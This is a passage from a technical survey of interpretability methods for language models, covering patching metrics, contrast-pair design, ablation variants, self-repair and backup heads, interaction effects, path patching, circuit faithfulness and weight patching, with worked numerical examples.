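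The choice of measure affects which token looks important. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks on prompts corrupted with noise, the last subject token had 1.74 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference, so by logit difference it no longer stands out as it did in causal tracing.

The logit difference and its equivalent for whole replies, the difference in log-probability, also have the advantage of cancelling out general effects. A head that makes every name or every fluent reply more likely raises both terms equally, so the difference doesn't change. But a patch that breaks the model can appear effective on this measure. Suppose the verse and prose replies start at log-probabilities of −46 and −40, a score of −6. A useful patch might raise the verse reply to −43. A destructive patch might reduce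 the model to near-random text and push both replies down to −90. The score is then 0, which counts as an effect of 50 percent, twice that of the useful patch. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately, which would show that both had become less likely.

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two runs give to every token t in the vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t))

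The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. In denoising, P is the clean run's output distribution, and the patch's effect is how much it reduces the divergence from P. This metric is useful when no single answer is a good measure of the effect. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) used it on a model that passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. It is less suitable for steering because it counts every change in the output, including those unrelated to the concept.

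Accuracy, the share of prompts the model gets right, is the crudest measure. If five heads each supply a fifth of what the model needs, patching any one of them may leave every answer wrong, so all five would appear useless. Running the model takes far more compute than calculating a score, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several measures from the same runs. When the measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

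### One layer or several at once

Patching several neighboring layers together can reveal an effect that no single layer shows, but that effect can be attributed only to the whole group. Zhang and Nanda compared patching layers together with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. When they corrupted the prompt with noise, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums. Patching single layers gave a weak peak.

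They suggest two explanations. The patched layers may jointly compute something that none could produce alone. Alternatively, patching a whole window may stop corrupted information from re-entering between its layers. When only one layer is restored, the layers right after it still add corrupted outputs.

A patching map made with windows of several layers doesn't identify which single layer to steer. Researchers usually plot a window's effect at its central layer, so with a ten-layer window, the effect plotted at layer 17 is the effect of ten layers together. Adding a vector to the MLP output of layer 17 alone may do little. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) covers whole models in blocks of eight or nine layers, so its results can likewise identify a block but not the layer within it.

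Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows of layers only if the effects are too small. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with the residual stream, one layer and position at a time, to find roughly where the information is, then patching individual heads and MLP blocks to find which components put it there.

### The contrast pair decides what the search finds

Patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which concept it can locate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with the same prompt in Italian locates components that handle language, and pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark. A third pair, ending in "the city of" and "the country of", locates components that determine which fact about the landmark the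 model retrieves.

Different prompt pairs can isolate different steps of the same task. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studied how a model remembers which item goes with which. In words, its base prompt is like "Ann has tea, Bob has milk, Ann has", which should end in "tea". The first test reverses the order: "Bob has milk, Ann has tea, Ann has". The right answer is still "tea", but if a head carries the position of Ann's drink, patching in its activation from the base prompt points the model to the first drink, so it answers "milk". This test identified two heads in the first layer. The second test keeps the people in place and swaps the drinks, which locates heads that carry the drink itself.

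Zhang and Nanda saw the same dependence in prompts with the names John and Mary. Corrupting the second "John" revealed most of the S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers, as measured by logit difference. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" instead revealed all three name movers and none of the S-inhibition heads. Someone who ran only one of these experiments would have chosen different heads to steer depending on which one they ran.

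The choice of prompt pair also determines which positions match. Wong and colleagues patched the residual stream at the line break after each answer option, matching options by letter. In Llama-3.2-3B, this recovered 94 percent of the effect when the second prompt moved the letters, but only 18 percent when it moved the contents. When the contents moved, the patch placed a state about one answer next to the text of another. Qwen3-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 72 percent recovered when the letters moved and 91 percent when the contents moved.

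A badly built pair of prompts can give a high score to the wrong component. Suppose someone pairs "Respond in verse. What is love?" with "Respond in prose. What is inflation?" The verse reply is a poem about love, and the prose reply is a paragraph about inflation. A head that carries the topic but nothing about verse would still score well, because patching it would make the poem about love more likely.

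Adding the reverse pair, with verse about inflation and prose about love, would not solve this. The topics would cancel in a difference in means, but patching scores each pair separately, and in both pairs the topic head moves the output towards the verse reply. The same prompts could therefore give a good steering vector but a misleading choice of where to apply it, which is why the two prompts in each pair must share a topic.

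Even a one-word change can alter more than the concept being studied. One of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' pairs for refusal is "Instructions to plant a bomb" and "Instructions to plant a flower". Changing the last word changes both the subject of the request and whether it is harmful, and the two replies differ in both respects. A head that carries only the subject could therefore score well. One control would be to patch between two harmless requests on different subjects and distrust heads that also score highly there.

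*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) gave models that read images a picture of an object in an unusual color, along with one of two prompts. One prompt asked for an answer from the picture, and the other for an answer from general knowledge. Because the picture was the same in both runs, patching should identify components that help determine which source the model uses, rather than those that only recognize the object.

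But patching also misses the components that process whatever the two prompts share. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" cannot find the components that make the answer a country, because both answers are countries. In the verse pair, patching would miss a head that responds to "Respond in" regardless of the style that follows, even if the model cannot follow the instruction without that head.

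The result also applies only to the kind of answer tested. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, patching located heads that Gemma-4-26B uses to match relations when it answers immediately. Setting the outputs of the three strongest heads to zero reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With the same heads set to zero, the model answered every question correctly when it could write out its reasoning first.

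## Ablation, backup components and interactions

Patching between a verse prompt and a prose prompt misses whatever the two runs have in common. Ablation can find some of those shared components because it removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it for a matching one. If the model can no longer write verse without a certain head, the head was necessary for verse. But every way of removing a component puts some other value in its place, and that value has effects of its own. Other components may also make up for the loss, so an important head can look unimportant.

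### What replaces the component

Write A(x) for a component's activation on prompt x. An ablation puts another value in its place and lets the later layers recompute.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | the average of A(x′) over a set of prompts x′ |
| Resample | A(x′) for one prompt x′ drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | A(x′) for a matched prompt x′ that lacks the concept |
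| Optimal | the constant a* that changes the model's predictions least |

Counterfactual ablation is another name for noising. The others need no matched prompt.

An experimenter can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the projection v̂·h measures how far the activation h lies along it, and the update is

h ← h − (v̂·h) v̂

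Zero-ablating the direction v̂ = (1, 0) sets an activation's first coordinate to zero, so (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). To mean-ablate the direction, the experimenter then adds c v̂, where c is the average projection onto v̂ over a set of prompts.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage that replacing a component's output can do. *Deletion* is the loss of the component's information about the prompt, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information. The new output may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may contradict what other components supply and produce combinations of activations that never occurred in training.

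Zero ablation is especially prone to this, since many components never output anything near zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that it gave noisy results when they mapped how GPT-2 small chooses between "John" and "Mary" in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They suggest that later parts of the model rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation also changes the length of the residual stream. The final rescaling divides the stream by a number proportional to its length, so shortening the stream amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most. Zero ablation reduced the divisor on all of those tokens, mean ablation on 98.75 percent and resample ablation on 90.66 percent. Zero-ablating a head in the last attention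 layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had contributed positively to it.

Mean ablation preserves the constant offset, but the average may be a value that no prompt produces. If a head outputs (2, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 2) for "John", its average is (1, 1), which signals a little of both. The average also keeps whatever all the prompts share. In Wang and colleagues' task, one name always appears twice, so an average over those prompts would still signal a repeated name. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names. Likewise, averaging a head's output over verse prompts preserves the information that verse was requested.

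Resample ablation replaces an activation with one the model produced on another prompt, which may encode a name that doesn't appear in the current prompt. Results also vary with the replacement chosen. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), a study of Chinchilla 7B, used replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect differed substantially between them.

Removing a direction can also overshoot. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every replacement value on one scale, λ. The value on the original prompt is λ = +1, the value on a matched prompt with the opposite answer is λ = −1, and the midpoint is λ = 0. If m is the midpoint and Δ is the matched value minus the original one, forcing the direction to the value v gives

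λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matched false one. Then m = 4 and Δ = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4. The experimenter meant to remove the difference between true and false, but has pushed the neuron far below its value on the false statement. If the two values were 1 and −1, zero would be the midpoint. Zeroing can therefore remove the difference cleanly along one direction but steer strongly in reverse along another.

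### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's solution is to search for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X with A set to a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction, L measures how far the edited model's prediction departs from it, and E averages over prompts. The search for a* starts from the component's mean and improves it by gradient descent. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about any particular prompt. Any other replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt does at least as much damage as a*, and Li and Janson attribute any extra damage entirely to spoofing.

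They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, again in the task with the two names. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the damage from zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that from resampling and 33.0 percent of that from the mean. By their reasoning, most of what the older methods measured was the effect of the replacement, not of the loss. Optimal ablation also ranked components most like counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. (A rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.)

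The method reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it, because every available constant may convey some information. It also treats a component as unimportant if a constant can stand in for it. A head that contributes the same vector to every prompt would score close to zero, even if the model would fail without it. The method therefore suits finding the heads that distinguish verse from prose, but not finding everything the model needs to write verse.

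### Necessary components and sufficient ones

Ablation, like noising, tests whether a component is necessary, not whether it is sufficient, and neither property implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

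Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the initial vectors of both words are all necessary, while denoising identifies only the neuron as sufficient. Restoring the head's output does not recover the answer because "Peace" is still missing, whereas the neuron's restored output already contains the result of everything before it. A late component may therefore be sufficient to produce an answer even if it computed little of it. This can be an advantage for steering, since the aim is to produce the behavior. The head that copies "Nobel" is necessary but would be a poor place to steer by itself.

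Running the same ablation on prose prompts shows whether removing a head stops the model from writing verse in particular or from writing anything coherent.

### Backup components

An ablation that does no harm is harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers (the heads that copy the correct name) at once, the gap between the logits of the two names fell by only 5 percent because other heads had taken over. They picked out the eight with the most direct influence after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Four behaved much like the originals. The other four were more mixed, including two that copied both names equally.

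In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own prompts and found a somewhat larger loss, 0.28 from a gap of 2.57. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so should encourage redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They named the behavior the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

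"The Hydra Effect" compares two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with all other outputs held fixed. The *total effect* is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and everything after it recomputes. On most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation should also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20. Late MLP blocks, which reduced the logit of the predicted token in the intact model, reduced it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, these two responses together offset about 70 percent of the drop in the logit that the ablation would otherwise have caused. The size of the direct effect predicted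 the compensation best at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92 percent of the variance.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect in single heads and on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 after they ablate it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

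Some of this compensation needs no backup component. The change in the final divisor, described above for zero ablation, made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as a rough indication. They traced another part to a small number of MLP neurons that had been cancelling the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In Llama-7B, the most active neuron of this kind made up for a tenth of one head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved differed between prompts.

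Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete self-repair does limited harm to a search for important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest. A head with a large effect still stands out when only 30 percent of that effect remains after self-repair. The search is most likely to miss borderline heads and heads that other components replace almost perfectly.

### Whether the compensation exists before the ablation

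The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components were already active. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models from different families. In each, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the verdict. They moved those neurons gradually from their normal value (λ = +1) to the value for the opposite answer (λ = −1) and measured the contribution of other components at each step. A component that switches on at some threshold would give a bent curve. Most gave a straight line:

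contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ differed reliably from zero for 68 of 81 directions in later layers. It was negative for 52 of them, meaning that the component opposed the main neurons' signal, and did so less as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues call these components counterweights. One in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 to the verdict in the intact model and +3.9 at the far end of the range they tested. Lines fitted to three doses predicted two held-out doses with R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the name task were also counterweights.

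They had selected the 81 directions for their effect on words such as "true" and "false", so the share of counterweights may differ in other sets of directions. The line also flattens beyond λ = −1. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a different division of the repair in GPT-2 XL. After ten heads were ablated, total repair was 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from a net increase in the contributions of components other than the ablated heads and the heads that suppress copying. That increase could include both new activity and relaxed counterweights, so the result doesn't show how much of the repair came from each.

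Opposition between components is also common in unedited models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The next layer cancelled some directions almost entirely and reinforced others. This pattern cannot explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without it.

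A steering vector also changes the residual stream, so later components may counteract it. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why some steering needs very large coefficients. They found that the next layer's ability to correct began to diminish once they had more than doubled a layer's output. They did not run steering experiments, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. Still, it is a reason to expect that a vector will need a larger coefficient along a direction the next layer cancels than along one it reinforces.

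### Finding a backup

A perfectly dormant backup has no effect when an experimenter ablates it in the intact model, and neither does a head that has nothing to do with the task. Gong and colleagues proved that scores computed from each head separately in the intact model can be identical for the two. Their solution is to ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them:

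score = (effect of ablating the candidate after removing the main heads) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

The new score recovers the eight known backup name movers better than the alternatives tested. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. The new score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the other intact-model scores and 0.603 for ordinary single ablation.

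To test whether any comparable damage would have revealed the same heads, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the ones most like the name movers in depth and effect on the output. Removing the 16 closest matches instead of the name movers gave an average of only 0.40. The method needs only two ablations per candidate and two shared reference runs, but the experimenter must already know which heads are the main ones.

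### Interaction effects

A component's effect can depend on what the rest of the model is doing, and backups are one case of this general problem. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that noising and denoising treat this dependence differently and therefore measure different quantities.

Let a be the prompt that has the concept and a′ the matched prompt that lacks it. Write M(a) for a component's activation on a, and Y(a, M(a′)) for the output when the model runs on a with the component's activation taken from a′. Y(a) and Y(a′) are the outputs of the unpatched runs. Noising then measures the *natural indirect effect*:

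NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*:

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

The difference between them is the *interaction effect*:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

so that NIE = PIE + INT. The terminology varies between authors. Pearl's indirect effect, in the example of the drug and the aspirin, corresponds to the PIE.

The invented verse example from the discussion of patching contains an interaction. Patching the head's verse output into the prose run raised the score from −6 to −3, so PIE = 3. Patching its prose output into the verse run lowered the score from 6 to 5, so NIE = 1. The interaction is 6 − (−3) − 5 + (−6) = −2, which means the head contributes less when the rest of the model is already producing verse.

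Two extreme cases show how misleading either measure can be. Suppose the output is 1 for verse and 0 for prose, and two heads carry the instruction. In one model either head alone is enough, while in another both are necessary. The table gives the results of patching one head in each of these models, and in a third model where each head supplies half of the output.

| | Y(a) | Y(a′) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a, M(a′)) | NIE | PIE | INT |
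|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both heads are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each head supplies half | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Noising gives two redundant heads a score of zero each, because the head left intact still produces verse. Denoising does the same to two heads that are both necessary, because one restored head cannot work without the other. The two methods agree only when the heads' contributions add. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) treats these cases as OR, AND and ADDER gates and proves that, across whole circuits, noising cannot recover complete OR gates and denoising cannot recover complete AND gates. Since most automated methods rely on noising, they tend to miss redundant components.

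### How often the two rankings disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head by NIE and by PIE on several tasks. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings correlated at 0.996 on subject–verb agreement, where the paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was only 0.15.

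They explain the differences with a formula:

INT = δ_M · H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. H is the average curvature of the output as a function of the residual stream. It measures how much the effect of one change depends on another. If later layers responded linearly to the stream, H would be zero and there would be no interaction.

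Interactions are small when the two prompts differ only slightly. Suppose the output is the component's value times the value of the rest, y = m × b, and both values are 1 on the second prompt. If both are 1.1 on the first prompt, PIE is 0.1 and NIE is 0.11, which is nearly the same. If both are 2 on the first prompt, PIE is 1 and NIE is 2. This explains why Vig and colleagues, who swapped "she" for "he", saw almost no interaction.

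However, close prompts are not always better, because they can make the rankings agree by hiding part of the mechanism. When the second prompt swaps the two names, both prompts contain a repeated name, so comparing them reveals little about the heads that detect repetition. All four of the circuit's induction heads, which help signal the repetition, then fall outside the top 26 by NIE. When the second prompt uses three unrelated names instead, one of these heads ranks second.

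The disagreement can be large for individual heads in GPT-2 small. Each label gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero, and ranks are out of the model's 144 heads.

| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the correct name | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) |
| L9H6 | copies the correct name | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) |
| L8H6 | directs attention away from the repeated name | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) |
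| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) |

Someone who used only noising would nearly discard the head with the largest PIE and place L9H6 among the most harmful heads in the model. With only denoising, they would miss the two heads with the largest NIE, which contribute almost nothing on their own because the prompt with three different names has no repetition for them to act on.

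A negative interaction does not prove that a head has a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ablating the three name movers and remeasuring the backup heads. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had negative interactions, yet their effects hardly changed. Another backup head, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A single head's interaction describes its relationship with the rest of the model as a whole, so finding which other heads are responsible requires ablating them together.

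### Testing sets of components

The effect of ablating a set of components equals the sum of their separate NIEs plus a correction for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. Measuring the components one at a time does not reveal these corrections. On a year-completion task in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second MLP block lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, so each block had partly compensated when only the other was ablated.

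The corrections can be large enough to make a bigger ablation less harmful. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the name task contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of those 26 with their values from a prompt with three other names, the gap between the two names' logits fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they did the same to all 144. The smaller ablation did more damage on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. This happened because the effect of the other 118 heads reversed when the circuit was ablated. With the circuit intact, replacing their outputs lowered the gap by 1.44, so they had been helping. After the circuit was ablated, replacing them raised the gap by 1.08, so they had been shifting the logits toward the wrong name.

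A test of many sets of heads can still miss those that reveal a problem. Wang and colleagues checked their circuit by removing the same heads from it and from the full model, then comparing the two scores. The scores were similar when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads with the same role. But a search that added one head at a time to the removed set to maximize the difference found sets where the scores differed by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the intact model's score.

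The k heads with the highest single scores may therefore not be the best k heads to steer. Suppose that patching either head A or head B from a verse run into a prose run raises the verse score by 3, but patching both also raises it by 3 because they are redundant. Head C adds 2 regardless of which other heads are patched. Heads D and E add 6 when patched together but nothing when patched separately. A ranking by single score selects A and B, for a gain of 3. A search that adds the most useful head at each step selects A and C, for a gain of 5. Finding the gain of 6 requires testing D and E as a pair.

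Testing every pair of 1,024 heads would take 523,776 tests per prompt, so the search needs a shortlist. A shortlist from denoising alone would leave out D and E. Noising would find them if both are necessary in the verse run, which is a reason to include the top heads from both rankings. A shortlist of 20 has 190 pairs, and choosing ten heads from it one at a time takes 155 tests, compared with 184,756 for every set of ten. Editing random sets of ten heads from the same layers shows how much of the gain comes merely from editing that many heads.

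The two rankings also suit different goals. PIE is more relevant for adding a concept at a single site, because denoising is closer to this kind of steering. Suppressing a concept that is already present is more like noising, and a backup component can compensate for an edit to one head. Ablation scores for separate heads don't measure joint effects or the ability to introduce a concept, which may be why they have been a poor guide to which heads to steer.

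The final comparison between sets of heads should use the actual steering vectors at their intended coefficients. A large coefficient can change a head's output much more than a patch does, and interactions tend to grow with the size of the change. A set that works well under patching may therefore behave differently under strong steering.

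## Tracing paths between components, and estimating many effects at once

A ranking of heads does not show how information travels between them. Patching a head changes everything it sends forward, so a head may score high because it writes the answer itself or because it sends information to another head that does. In the John and Mary task, patching finds both the S-inhibition heads, which turn attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers, which copy the other name to the output. The scores don't show that the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers.

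Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, illustrate the problem with a network of two blocks, f₀ and f₁, that add their outputs to a shared stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x can reach the output in four ways: unchanged, through f₀ alone, through f₁ alone, or through f₀ and then f₁. Both blocks may matter even if the route through f₀ and then f₁ carries nothing, because f₁ may read directions in the stream that f₀ never writes to. A list of important components would be the same whether or not that route carries anything. The number of routes doubles with every block. GPT-2 small has 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks, which gives about 16.8 million routes, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

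### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test one connection at a time. It changes what one component, the sender, passes to another, the receiver. In a typical original prompt, Mary and John go to a store and John hands over a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". The new prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names. To test whether a head h influences a receiver r:

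1. Run both prompts and store all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again, but give h its output from the new prompt. Freeze every other attention head, which means holding its output at the value stored from the original prompt. Let the MLP blocks and normalization steps recompute.
3. Record the input that r would receive in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen. Replace only the input of r with the recorded one, and let everything after r recompute.
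5. Measure how far the gap between the two names' logits has moved from its original value.

Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks any route from h to r that passes through another head. Routes through MLP blocks stay open, so a "direct" connection in this method can still pass through them. The receiver can be a head's query or key input, which affects where the head attends, or its value input, which affects what it copies.

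To measure a head's direct effect on the answer, the experimenter chooses the final residual stream as the receiver. Suppose patching a head in the ordinary way lowers the score by 3, but patching only its path to the final stream lowers it by 0.5. Then most of the head's effect must be indirect, passing through later heads. The indirect part is exactly 2.5 only if the direct and indirect routes don't interact.

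### GPT-2's circuit for choosing a name

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first patching each head's path to the final stream. Patching the paths from L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the name movers, sharply reduced the gap in favor of the correct name. Patching the paths from L10H7 and L11H10 increased the gap, so those two heads normally reduce it. To confirm that the name movers copy names, they multiplied the stream at a name's position by each head's value and output matrices and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

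They then searched for heads that influence the name movers' queries and found the four S-inhibition heads, L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. When they patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They also found two groups of heads that influence the values of the S-inhibition heads. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, while induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first. The induction heads can find that word because two earlier heads, L2H2 and L4H11, have marked it as following "John".

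Path patching identifies a route but not what travels along it. The S-inhibition heads could be sending the repeated name or its position in the sentence. To separate these, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from sentences where the name, the position or both had changed. The resulting gap between the logits was close to

2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal)

where each signal is 1 if it matches the original sentence and −1 if it points to the other name, and the name signal is 0 for an unrelated name. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

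### Circuits and faithfulness

A *circuit* is a set of components and connections that reproduces a behavior when the rest of the model is ablated or patched. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the full model's behavior it reproduces. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their 26 heads except the MLP blocks, which they left alone. The gap between the logits was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87 percent of it. Researchers now often subtract a baseline:

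faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score, C the circuit, M the full model, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the ablated one.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model has two identical routes and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct name. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, even though it left out heads they had shown to affect the answer.

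Another way to test a circuit is to use it to predict the model's mistakes. This circuit finds the right name by detecting which name appears twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John. On these prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length was not the cause.

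A plausible pathway may explain much less than it seems to. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence. In this account, an earlier head marks each word with the word before it, and the induction head matches the current word against those marks and copies the word that came next. Working with a two-layer model, they kept the proposed paths on the real text and fed every other path into the induction heads from unrelated text. On their scale, 0 percent is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter, and 100 percent means the replacement never changes the model's loss. The standard account scored 28.2 percent. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that mostly attend to the current word raised the score to 48.6 percent. The standard account had identified some of the routes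 but omitted much of what the heads used.

### Where a signal starts and where a capability is written

In the two-name circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads produce the signal that a name is repeated, the S-inhibition heads gather and route that signal, and the name movers turn it into output. All of these heads can score well in patching, so a high score is poor evidence that a head produces the signal rather than gathering it from other heads.

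Even the earliest useful activation doesn't reveal which weights give the model the capability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, look for those weights by comparing a base model with a version trained to follow instructions. Both models get the same input. The method copies the weights of one head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model, then measures how much of the difference between the models this recovers:

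effect = (base with copied weights − base) / (trained − base)

The score is the cosine similarity between the residual stream at one layer and a vector for the instruction, so it doesn't measure the text directly. For each instruction, Sun and colleagues computed the vector as the difference in mean activations between prompts with and without the instruction. They chose the layer where adding this vector to the base model best recovered the behavior. They used six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters. They left out the other IFEval tasks because their vectors were too weak, so the results may not apply to instructions without a clear direction.

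For comparison, they also patched activations from the trained model into the base model. On the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, this mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the top middle-layer heads badly damaged the behavior, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more.

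Sun and colleagues conclude that early neurons produce the instruction signal, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into text. Three further results fit this account. The important middle-layer heads paid more attention to the instruction after training. Working backwards from the top 20 heads, the search found neurons that overlapped with those from weight patching by an average of 35 percent across the six tasks, and by 54 percent for the best-matching head in each task. Later neurons also had more readable effects on the vocabulary than early ones. The particular neurons differed between tasks, and restoring the 2,000 early neurons found for one task usually helped that task most.

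The method can find only what changed between the two models, so a component that the trained model uses but the base model already had would score zero. It also copies only a head's query and output matrices, because several heads may share the same keys and values. If training stored part of the capability in the key or value matrices, the method would underestimate the role of attention.

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, qualifies the account but doesn't test its central claim. He also compared fine-tuned models with their base models, but he swapped activations rather than weights, so his results show where the new behavior passes through the network, not where training changed the weights to produce it. He fine-tuned Pythia-410M separately on math problems, general-knowledge questions and biomedical questions, then patched its 384 attention heads and 24 MLP blocks and measured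 the effect on the log-probability of the reference answer. The five best components recovered 93 percent of the improvement on general knowledge and 103 percent on biomedicine, but only 34 percent on math.

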